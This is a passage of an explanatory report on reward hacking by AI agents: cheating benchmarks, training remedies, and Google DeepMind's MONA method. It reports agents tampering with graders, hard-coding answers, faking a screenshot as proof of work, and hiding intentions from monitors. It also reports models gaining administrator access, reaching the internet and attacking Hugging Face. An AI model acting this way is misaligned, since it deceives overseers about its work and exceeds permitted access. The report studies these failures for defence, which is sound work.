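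Thaman also made the honest work harder without changing the loopholes, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, including the two whose rate had been zero. Agents cheated more on long chains of tasks, and the rate rose sharply at the fifth step, the first whose result they couldn't check themselves.

In *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), the older models rarely cheated on well-specified programming problems. The researchers gave three commercial coding agents 154 difficult problems each, with tests the agents could read and edit. The reported percentages correspond to 13 cases of hard-coded answers and one modified test file. Nine of the 13 came from only nine ambiguous problems per agent, where the tests might reject a valid answer. An agent often couldn't pass those tests honestly, so hard-coding the answers is weaker evidence of a general tendency to cheat.

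Newer and harder tests give much higher rates. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents in ten kinds of task, most of which had a planted clue to something the agent wasn't supposed to use. For example, an agent asked to work out where a photograph was taken might find that the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. It counts as cheating only if it tries to read the file. Average cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with known shortcuts, and its judges classed 57.1% of runs as reward hacking.

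Language models can also exploit the reward in the small test environments that researchers once used for simpler agents. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests leading models on AI Safety Gridworlds, the DeepMind collection that includes the rocks-and-diamonds grid. Without any training on the grids, the models earned high observed reward but did poorly on the hidden safety objectives. Some behaviour that looked safe came from the models misunderstanding the task.

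METR's Frontier Risk Report covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and privately told it about incidents. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to have completed them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

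Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* cites the same report's figures of 44 incidents and cheating in 16% of successful runs on the hardest tasks. In one incident, an agent faked a screenshot of a web application and presented it as proof that the work was done, which is a form of input tampering aimed at a person. In another, an agent saw the correct answer by accident, then widened its confidence interval so that its estimate wouldn't look suspiciously precise.

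The newest models from two companies score much better on at least one test. In December, Cawley (2026) reported on results from Gray Swan, an AI security company, in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, against 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test has only 25 scenarios.

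### How much of it is tampering

The behaviours counted as reward hacking or cheating differ between these studies. The table groups some of them by what the agent changes and lists the most direct way to block each one.

| Behaviour | Reported by | Kind | Direct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the evaluator with one that always reports success | METR | Tampering with the reward function | Protected copy of the evaluator |
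| Changes the target number in the problem file | Khalifa and colleagues | Tampering with the reward function | Protected copy of the problem |
| Returns an object equal to everything | METR | Tampering with inputs | Strict checks on what the program returns |
| Stops the scorer from measuring the real running time | METR | Tampering with inputs | Timer the agent can't affect |
| Copies answers from the grader's files | Thaman | Other reward hacking | No access to those files |
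| Hard-codes answers to visible tests | Gabor and colleagues | Other reward hacking | Hidden tests, which may still miss errors |
| Reads a planted answer or a colleague's work | Phan and colleagues | Other reward hacking | No access to that material |

Current-reward-function optimization would deal with the first two rows. Belief-based rewards address the next two, and none of the designs addresses the last three.

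Some cases are hard to classify. In one run of Thaman's benchmark, an agent had to train a small machine-learning model and report its accuracy. It read the checking program, saw that the program never loaded the model, and submitted an empty file along with plausible invented figures. Thaman classes this as skipping steps. One could equally call it input tampering, because the checker treats the figures as a measurement. As in the older grid worlds, the classification depends on what the designer counts as part of the reward process.

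With that caveat, tampering appears to make up a minority of the reward hacking found in the benchmarks. In Thaman's results, the two most common categories were skipping or faking steps (31% of exploits) and using leaked information (24%). Tampering was the most common category only for o3. In each of CheatBench's ten categories, the clearest act of cheating does not involve tampering with the grader. Rogero cites a June 2026 audit in which Cursor, a maker of programming tools, examined 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

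These proportions partly reflect which loopholes the benchmark designers chose to plant, and leaving an answer where the agent can find it is easier than building a grader the agent can corrupt. They don't establish how often models tamper during training at a laboratory, but they support the view that eliminating tampering would leave most of the observed cheating in place.

### Repaired graders and environments

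Developers have responded to reward hacking mainly by changing the graders, environments, prompts or feedback used in training, while leaving the agent's objective as it is. They also use other models to monitor an agent's actions and written reasoning for signs of cheating.

The most direct way to reduce reward hacking is to repair the environment. Thaman randomized the benchmark's intermediate results, had the program verify each step explicitly, protected the grader with stricter rules, and let agents read fewer files. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the repairs didn't hinder honest work.

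Protecting the grader reduced exploits by 41.5%, more than any other single change. Restricting file access reduced them by 36.9%. These changes correspond to two precautions the coding agent's developer could take: grading with a saved copy of the tests and hiding the tests from the agent.

The experiment tested models in a safer environment only after they had been trained elsewhere. It shows that repairing an environment removes opportunities to hack, but not whether training in a repaired environment produces a model that would behave well if those opportunities returned. METR also recommends making repairs during training. When a monitor catches a hack, METR suggests that developers fix the scoring function and avoid punishing the model.

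Removing cheating examples from the training data can also reduce reward hacking. In *Countdown-Code*, the researchers removed the 1.2% of demonstrations that cheated and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then hardly ever hacked, and it solved about 78% of problems honestly, more than with any other fix they tried. This works only if someone can identify the bad demonstrations, which was easy in a number game and may be much harder in a large software project.

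Models can also find new exploits after developers fix the old ones. Rogero reports that OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for over two months. They first used it to pass messages and later gained administrator privileges. OpenAI noticed in early July 2026, when the system crashed. It revoked the models' access, patched the flaws and continued training. Within days, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system. Soon afterwards, they gained access to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on tests.

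An agent that can find unknown software flaws can use routes that nobody thought to close. This fits Everitt and colleagues' early doubt that barriers around the reward process would hold against increasingly capable agents.

### Changed instructions

METR tested whether telling a model not to cheat would stop it from reward hacking, running o3 20 times on an optimisation task with each prompt wording. In the results, which Rogero reprints, o3 planned to hack in 80% of runs under the original prompt, 80% when told not to cheat, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when asked to use only methods the designer intended. These differences mean little with so few runs, but the instructions clearly didn't solve the problem.

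Later tests found slightly better results from instructions against cheating. In *BAITBENCH*, a warning about invalid methods lowered the rate of reward hacking by 6.2 percentage points. In *CheatBench*, reminders reduced cheating substantially for some agents, although Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when told to do its own work. Phan and colleagues avoid explicit bans in their main test because a ban signals that someone may be checking for the banned behaviour.

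In inoculation prompting, the developer instead tells the model during training to exploit the loophole, or says that doing so is acceptable. The grader and the rewards stay the same. The developer removes this instruction when people use the model.

Policy-gradient training makes a rewarded action more likely given the text that comes before it. Rewarding a hack after an ordinary request therefore makes the model more likely to cheat on ordinary requests. If the prompt includes the extra instruction, the same reward makes the model more likely to cheat when asked to. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes this as moving the trigger for the behaviour out of the normal range of prompts. The policy-gradient formula doesn't guarantee that the model will cheat only when instructed to, so that has to be established by experiment.

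*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports an experiment that trained a small Qwen model to imitate programs that all cheated by passing the one test in the prompt and failing the others. When the training prompts included an instruction encouraging this cheating, the model wrote more correct programs and fewer hacks after training. Four instructions unrelated to hacking worked much less well. This suggests that the benefit depends on the content of the instruction and doesn't come merely from making training prompts look different from later ones.

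Anthropic's researchers used the method against the wider misbehaviour in their study. Rogero calls it more successful than ordinary training on human feedback, but reports that the researchers recommend it only as one defence among several. Why it works is still poorly understood. Rogero also cites a 2026 paper by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that common interventions can leave misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it.

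Inoculation prompting is meant to control what the model learns from hacking, not to reduce hacking during training. The model is still expected to take the A → T₂ → R path in the coding-agent diagram. This fix is the furthest from the causal approach because the instruction doesn't change the agent's opportunities or rewards, so a diagram of the environment looks the same with or without it.

A newer variant labels each training example with a description of how the answer will be evaluated. The aim is to teach the model how its behaviour should change as evaluation gets stricter. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tests this in two deliberately small experiments.

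### Penalties for detected hacks

A developer can also lower the reward when a detector finds a hack. Khalifa and colleagues gave 1 for an honest solution, 1 − p for a hack and 0 for a failure, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. A hack therefore still paid more than failing. If a model can solve a problem honestly with probability s, an honest attempt is worth s on average, so honesty pays better only when

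s > 1 − p.

With p = 0.25, the model must succeed at least three times in four for honesty to be worthwhile, and with p = 0.75, only one time in four. This fits the finding that larger penalties worked better. It also shows why a weak model may keep cheating on a hard task. The path test, which ignores the strength of an incentive, would give the same result for all three penalties.

The researchers compared penalties with other fixes on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they had found most prone to hacking. Every fix brought hacking below 20%, but the fixes differed in how much of the model's ability to do tasks honestly they preserved.

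| Fix | What the developer changes | Honest solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ban on changing the tests | Training prompt | Fall to zero |
| Milder ban | Training prompt | Settle near 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Training prompt | Fall early, then partly recover |
| Penalty | Reward for detected hacks | Recover and keep improving |
| Removing cheating demonstrations | Data for the imitation stage | Reach about 78% |

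Penalties also reduced cheating on HumanEval, from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. The weaker result for inoculation prompting doesn't contradict Anthropic's, because Khalifa and colleagues measured performance on a single game with a small model, whereas Anthropic wanted to prevent hacking from spreading into deception and sabotage.

Detection was unusually easy in this game because every hack visibly changed a file. In other settings, the detector is itself an imperfect grader. METR warns that penalties may teach a model to cheat in ways the detector misses, and cites experiments in which strong training pressure had this effect. In one of these experiments, at OpenAI, the model stopped revealing its intentions in its written reasoning but kept hacking. The tampering agents in DeepMind's REALab had learned to evade a detector in much the same way.

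Penalizing suspected cheating can also reduce honest solutions. In *hacktrace* (2026), the reward for a program is R − λψ, where ψ is a detector's suspicion score and λ sets the size of the penalty. Honest programs can look suspicious too, so they can also lose reward. Under one version of the penalty, the model solved only 6.2% of problems honestly after 360 training steps. When the penalty applied only to scores above 0.5, the model solved 17.1% honestly, but cheating late in training was higher, at 5.2%. A detector trained on more complete labels gave the best combination, with 26.2% honest solutions and 0.5% cheating.

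Developers often use a reward model trained on people's preferences to score answers whose quality no test can check. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) add penalties that are updated during training. A language model periodically reads a sample of answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A second model applies them to every answer. In counselling and creative writing, this allowed longer training before quality declined, and external benchmark scores improved. Without the penalties, some habits spread to most answers and even into the trained model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored.

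The model that writes the penalties can be wrong, and agents can learn to exploit any new reward. Phan and colleagues mention a training run that Anthropic had to roll back, partly because its agents had learned to earn a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers.

### What rates can and cannot settle

Experiments have measured how often agents cheat, how the habit spreads and how much remedies reduce honest performance, none of which incentive diagrams estimate. Each result, however, is specific to a particular model and environment. In CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in five of the ten categories, but it opened the planted proof or took an equivalent step in 62% of mathematical research tasks. Phan and colleagues note that a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they had planned. A missing path in a correct incentive diagram supports a stronger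 conclusion, but only about one variable.

Researchers also disagree about whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero lists one study that found they do, except among Claude models, another that found they do, except among GPT models, and a third that found the opposite. Gabor and colleagues saw less hacking in newer Anthropic reasoning models, but could not rule out that these models still hack on tasks harder than the ones tested. Thaman's results on harder variants make that explanation plausible.

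The experiments provide even less evidence about motives. Rogero describes a study that trained o3 on statements about the preferences of users, developers and the grading program, then tested what it did when those preferences conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as its reinforcement learning progressed. This is evidence against Turner's prediction that ordinary training won't produce models that prefer reward to the task, though following a grader's stated preferences in a test is not the same as seeking reward everywhere.

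Other behaviour looks less like pursuing a settled goal. In one CheatBench run, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein to show its manager what it could do. After seven designs failed, it found a colleague's submission. It reasoned that using the submission would misrepresent its own abilities and decided to work independently, but its next command opened the colleague's file.

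## MONA, a training method justified by an incentive diagram

Some reward hacks take more than one step. For example, a coding agent that writes both the tests for a task and the program that has to pass them can write tests so easy that a useless program passes. This hack needs both steps, because the easy tests alone gain the agent little and the useless program would fail proper tests. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is a training method meant to prevent such multi-step hacks even when nobody can recognise them.

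Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma, David Lindner and four colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the method in *MONA*, published in July 2025 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The method is the clearest case of causal-incentive design applied to language models. The researchers changed the training objective and used a causal influence diagram to prove which incentives the change removes.

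The researchers expected that correcting the reward after each hack would stop working once agents find strategies that people can't evaluate. They therefore wanted an agent to learn only long-term plans whose value an overseer can see in advance.

### Rewarding a forecast

An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns to choose the action at step i that maximises the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …,

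where the discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Because of the later terms, training can reinforce an action that earns nothing now but makes a large reward possible afterwards. A myopic agent maximises only rᵢ, so it gets no such foresight from training. MONA keeps the myopia and adds a second reward. The agent maximises

rᴵᵢ + rᴬᵢ,

where rᴵ is the instantaneous reward for the action and rᴬ is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a reward model trained on people's preferences or another language model. It may spend a long time on the forecast, and it may read the agent's own explanation of the action, but it must not use what the action actually led to.

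This requires only a small change to policy-gradient training. After collecting a set of episodes, the training program splits them into single steps, adds the approval to each step's reward and makes the usual update. Each action then becomes more or less likely according to its own total, regardless of what happened later in the episode.

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on the agent that writes its own tests. The researchers give the reward for the tests one tenth the weight of the reward for the program. Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 for quality and trivial ones 0.8, and the agent's programs pass 60% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. With γ = 1, an ordinary agent gets a total reward of 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 with thorough tests and 0.08 + 1 = 1.08 with trivial ones, so it learns to write trivial tests. A MONA agent's first step earns 0.09 with thorough tests and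 0.08 with trivial ones, so it learns to write thorough tests.

### The incentive theorem

In the diagram for ordinary training, each action aᵢ has an arrow to sᵢ, the state it produces. Each state has arrows to the next state and to its reward, and every reward is a utility node. In the diagram for MONA, the only utility nodes for the decision aᵢ are rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ, and both depend on sᵢ.

The paper's Theorem 3.1 compares the two agents' instrumental control incentives. An agent has such an incentive on a variable if it could influence that variable as a means to more utility. When an ordinary agent chooses aᵢ, it has an incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode, whereas a MONA agent has one only on sᵢ, rᴵᵢ and rᴬᵢ.

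The proof uses the path test from *Agent Incentives*. For an ordinary agent, the path aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ passes through every later state and ends at a reward that counts. A MONA agent's action affects the same later states, but no path leads from them to rᴵᵢ or rᴬᵢ. The theorem's claim that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence later states is slightly too strong, because a path shows only that such an incentive is possible. The safety argument depends only on the claim that a MONA agent has no such incentive, which the path test does establish.

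The theorem also shows that an agent trained with MONA still has an incentive to make the overseer wrongly believe that its current action is useful. However, it cannot gain by using one step to make the overseer easier to fool at the next.

### What came from earlier research

One of MONA's designers, answering comments on a blog post about *MONA*, traced the idea behind the method to Paul Christiano's writing on approval and to Jonathan Uesato, who had led DeepMind's work on decoupled approval. In a podcast interview with Filan (2025), Lindner also said that the ideas were not new and that the team's contribution was a specific formulation for language-model agents. The idea did not come from causal diagrams, but the diagram gave the researchers a precise way to state and prove why the method should work.

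*MONA* takes its notation, its definition of an incentive and the path test from *Agent Incentives*, and thanks Tom Everitt for conversations about applying them. It describes the recommender trained on predicted clicks as a special case of MONA with no reward from the environment. It also describes decoupled approval, one of the earlier designs, as having a similar aim but depending on stronger assumptions.

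Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA doesn't require the designer to mark a delicate state or estimate its natural course. It leaves every later reward out of the objective, whichever path leads to it, so the designer doesn't need a causal model of the environment. Carey had named the need for such a model as a main obstacle to using incentive concepts. However, leaving out later rewards removes the agent's good reasons to plan ahead along with the bad ones, and the overseer has to replace the good reasons.

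MONA also does not use decoupling, so an agent can still gain reward by taking an action that corrupts its own score, as the REALab agents trained on approval alone could.

### Tests written by the agent

The researchers ran two experiments with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and one in a grid world. In the language-model experiments, the ordinary and MONA agents received the same rewards, but only ordinary training passed the reward for the second step back to the first.

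The first experiment used 1,149 short Python problems, 649 of them for training. The agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program. A second copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness but was not told to check how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the fraction of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

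After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking the reward. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The length penalty was 0.002 per character, so this program's penalty was 0.016 lower than if it had called Python's sorting function. Later the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

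Across ten random seeds, the ordinary agent earned more of the reward it was trained on, while the MONA agent did better on tests that neither agent had seen. Both agents had tried multi-step hacks during training, so a failure to find the hacks does not explain why the MONA agent avoided them.

Filan questioned whether myopia explained this result. A trivial test can be correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would score it as highly as a thorough test, and MONA would give the agent no incentive to choose one over the other. Lindner replied that the grader probably favoured thorough tests somewhat, as a person would, and that the team had not tried a grader that judged correctness alone. The experiment shows that MONA removed the extra reward for trivial tests, but the tests the agent wrote instead also depended on the grader's preferences and the model's existing tendencies.

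### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the agent summarised an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. A monitor, again a copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash, penalised summaries that discussed or hinted at the applicant's nationality. The decision earned +1 if it matched the label in the data and −1 if not.

The researchers had biased those labels so that Welsh applicants were always accepted and English ones always rejected. Nationality therefore predicted the right answer every time, while whether the applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent that ignored nationality could average a reward of at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

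The ordinary agent scored well above that limit, and the MONA agent came close to it. The monitor rarely penalised either of them. To check what the decisions depended on, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and kept everything else the same, including the label. The ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not, so nationality was causing the ordinary agent's decisions even though its summaries passed the monitor.

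The researchers added results to the paper a few months after its first version. In one run they had accidentally reversed the monitor's sign, so it rewarded the agent for discussing nationality. The ordinary agent still didn't mention it, so the penalty was not needed to produce the concealment. The other results barely changed. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

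To test whether the hack required two steps, they also gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in ordinary training, the copy could exploit the summaries almost as well as the agent. Later the agent did much better, which suggests that it had learned to coordinate its summary with its own later decision.

The MONA agent's good performance is a little surprising, because its first step received no reward for including useful facts. Lindner attributed the result to short applications and the lack of a length limit on summaries, which let the model repeat nearly everything relevant. He expected performance to drop with long applications and short summaries, unless the overseer also approved of useful content.

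The revision also reports an experiment in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents sometimes started doing this but always returned to competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so the experiment couldn't show a difference between the methods.

### A camera in a grid world

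The third experiment allowed longer plans. An agent on a small grid receives a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and a penalty of 0.01 per step. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in, because the designer wants only one box there. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can get both boxes into the hole. The reward for the second box offsets the penalty for 100 steps, and an episode lasts at most 50, so the detour always increases the agent's total reward if there is time for it.

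Here the researchers had to construct the approval. They trained a policy on a corrected reward that penalised every box after the first, and used its expected reward from each position as the approval. Blocking the camera doesn't help a policy that stops after one box, so doing so earned no extra approval. The MONA agent pushed in one box. When the researchers let the agent plan further ahead, it began to block the camera, and with a long enough horizon it always did.

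A real overseer's forecasts would be less accurate, so the researchers added random noise to the approval. The agent then had to plan several steps ahead to complete the task, but it could still do so without hacking over a range of planning horizons. Lindner told Filan that the noise had done much less damage than he expected. He also called random noise a fairly mild test, because a person's mistakes may consistently favour the wrong actions.

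The researchers also started MONA training from a neural-network policy that always blocked the camera. The policy unlearned this hack in about as many steps as a new agent took to learn the task. This is the best evidence that the changed objective matters, because failure to discover the hack can't explain the result.

### When approval depends on outcomes

The theorem assumes that approval is a judgement of the present action, and the researchers tested what happens when it isn't. In the loan task, they gave each summary to a frozen model, which made the decision, and used the resulting score as the approval for the summary. Because the frozen model never learned, the agent could not coordinate with its future self.

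Hacking returned anyway when the agent learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to decide by nationality. These summaries earned high approval because the decisions matched the biased labels. Approval now depended on the outcome that MONA had removed from the objective, which reopened the path from summary to decision to reward.

The approval in the grid world also came from a policy's expected results, but it caused no hacking because that policy would never push in a second box. The frozen loan model, however, could complete a hack without being trained to. *MONA* lists several ways to form approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

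| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | Agent can use only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Overseer may misjudge the action |
| Overseer relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Predictor may foresee a high reward without reporting that it comes from a hack |
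| Overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the result | Agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | Hacks that work in the simulator pay |
| Agent finishes the task in reality | Same incentives as ordinary training |

The second method is the one the researchers expect to suit most tasks, and they describe the main language-model experiments as using it.

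An overseer who predicts the results of an agent's actions, without observing them, can still approve a hack. Filan pointed out that an overseer who doesn't foresee the hack's payoff has no reason to approve the preparation for it, and one who understands the whole hack can refuse. The danger arises when the overseer correctly predicts a good result but not how the agent will get it. For example, the agent might set up a company that will reliably make a profit by means the overseer can't anticipate. Lindner agreed that designers must avoid this kind of approval but said the team had no general method for doing so.

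### Remaining hacks and lost performance

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the coding experiment, the agent sometimes hard-coded the answers to its tests. The penalty for long programs discouraged this, but MONA did not. Another single-step hack is flattery that earns a chatbot a high rating for one reply.

Much therefore depends on what the developer counts as a step. The agent in the earlier leap-year example can change a test's expected answer from 28 to 29. If each command is a step, the reward for that edit depends only on the overseer's judgment of it, and passing the test later adds nothing. If the whole repair is one step and the grader runs the edited tests at the end, MONA is the same as ordinary training and the edit increases the reward. Lindner advised choosing the longest step in which the model could not do catastrophic or irreversible harm. Longer steps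 let the agent find better strategies, but they also give it more ways to deceive the overseer.

The agent may also perform worse, because it won't learn a good strategy whose value the overseer can't see. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake, so a program trained on their approval would probably not have learned to play it. Filan thought the example was weaker than it looks, because strong players took the move seriously once they saw it. He suggested training a Go program on the approval of a good amateur and measuring how much better it became than its overseer.

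In theory, a MONA agent can improve somewhat on its overseer. The paper proves that if the approval exactly equals the future reward an expert would collect after the agent's action, a perfectly trained MONA agent earns at least as much reward as the expert from every state. The proof concerns the reward as written, so it does not show that the agent does what the designer wanted.

There is no guarantee that shorter horizons are safer or that longer ones yield more reward. The researchers give an example with two routes. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100 in turn, and the second gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first route and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9, takes the second route and ends with −91. A myopic agent can therefore follow a good plan by chance, but it can also take the first step of a hack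 if that step happens to look attractive.

The theorem also covers only the incentives that MONA training creates. A model may have long-term goals from other training, or reason its way to an action that commits its future self to a plan. *MONA* treats this as a reasonable concern and offers no guarantee against it. The grid-world agent did unlearn a hack, but the researchers had trained it in the environment where the hack occurred.

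For these reasons, and because they considered the risks from existing systems limited, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the models of early 2025, except where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They advised developers to improve monitoring first and saw MONA as preparation for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect or fix. One of them commented on the blog post that there was little serious reward hacking at the time. METR's findings on o3 later that year weakened this argument.

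### Later tests and use

In the original grid experiment, the approval came from a policy trained on the correct reward. The main follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), replaced that policy with a learned overseer made of two simple classifiers. One estimated the probability that an action was part of intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it was part of a hack. The approval was the first estimate minus the second.

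| Training | Hacked the reward | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, perfect approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that Google DeepMind released, so they confirm the original results but do not independently replicate them. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

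Heath attributes the low success rate to insufficient training. An agent that usually fails to push even one box into the hole will rarely push in two, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that the learned overseer was safe. Most of the new results also come from a single random seed. A longer run might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

Nobody has yet shown how MONA performs on a realistic language-model task. The team wanted to, but Lindner told Filan that their models explored too poorly on longer tasks for any reinforcement learning to work. He expected such a test to be much easier by mid-2025, but by then the core team had moved on to other projects.

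A limited search found no report of a company using MONA to train a released model. In April 2025, Google DeepMind described MONA as research and as the first demonstration that short-term optimization makes language models safer. A reader of the blog post asked why companies weren't already using the method if it worked, and one of the designers answered that it often lowers the reward developers can measure.

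Companies use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually rate single responses and the model learns to get higher ratings, which is why Lindner called it "kind of MONA already". The two methods differ more on long tasks. A developer might let an agent work for a day and grade the result, whereas Lindner suggested letting it work for perhaps an hour and judging whether its approach was good.
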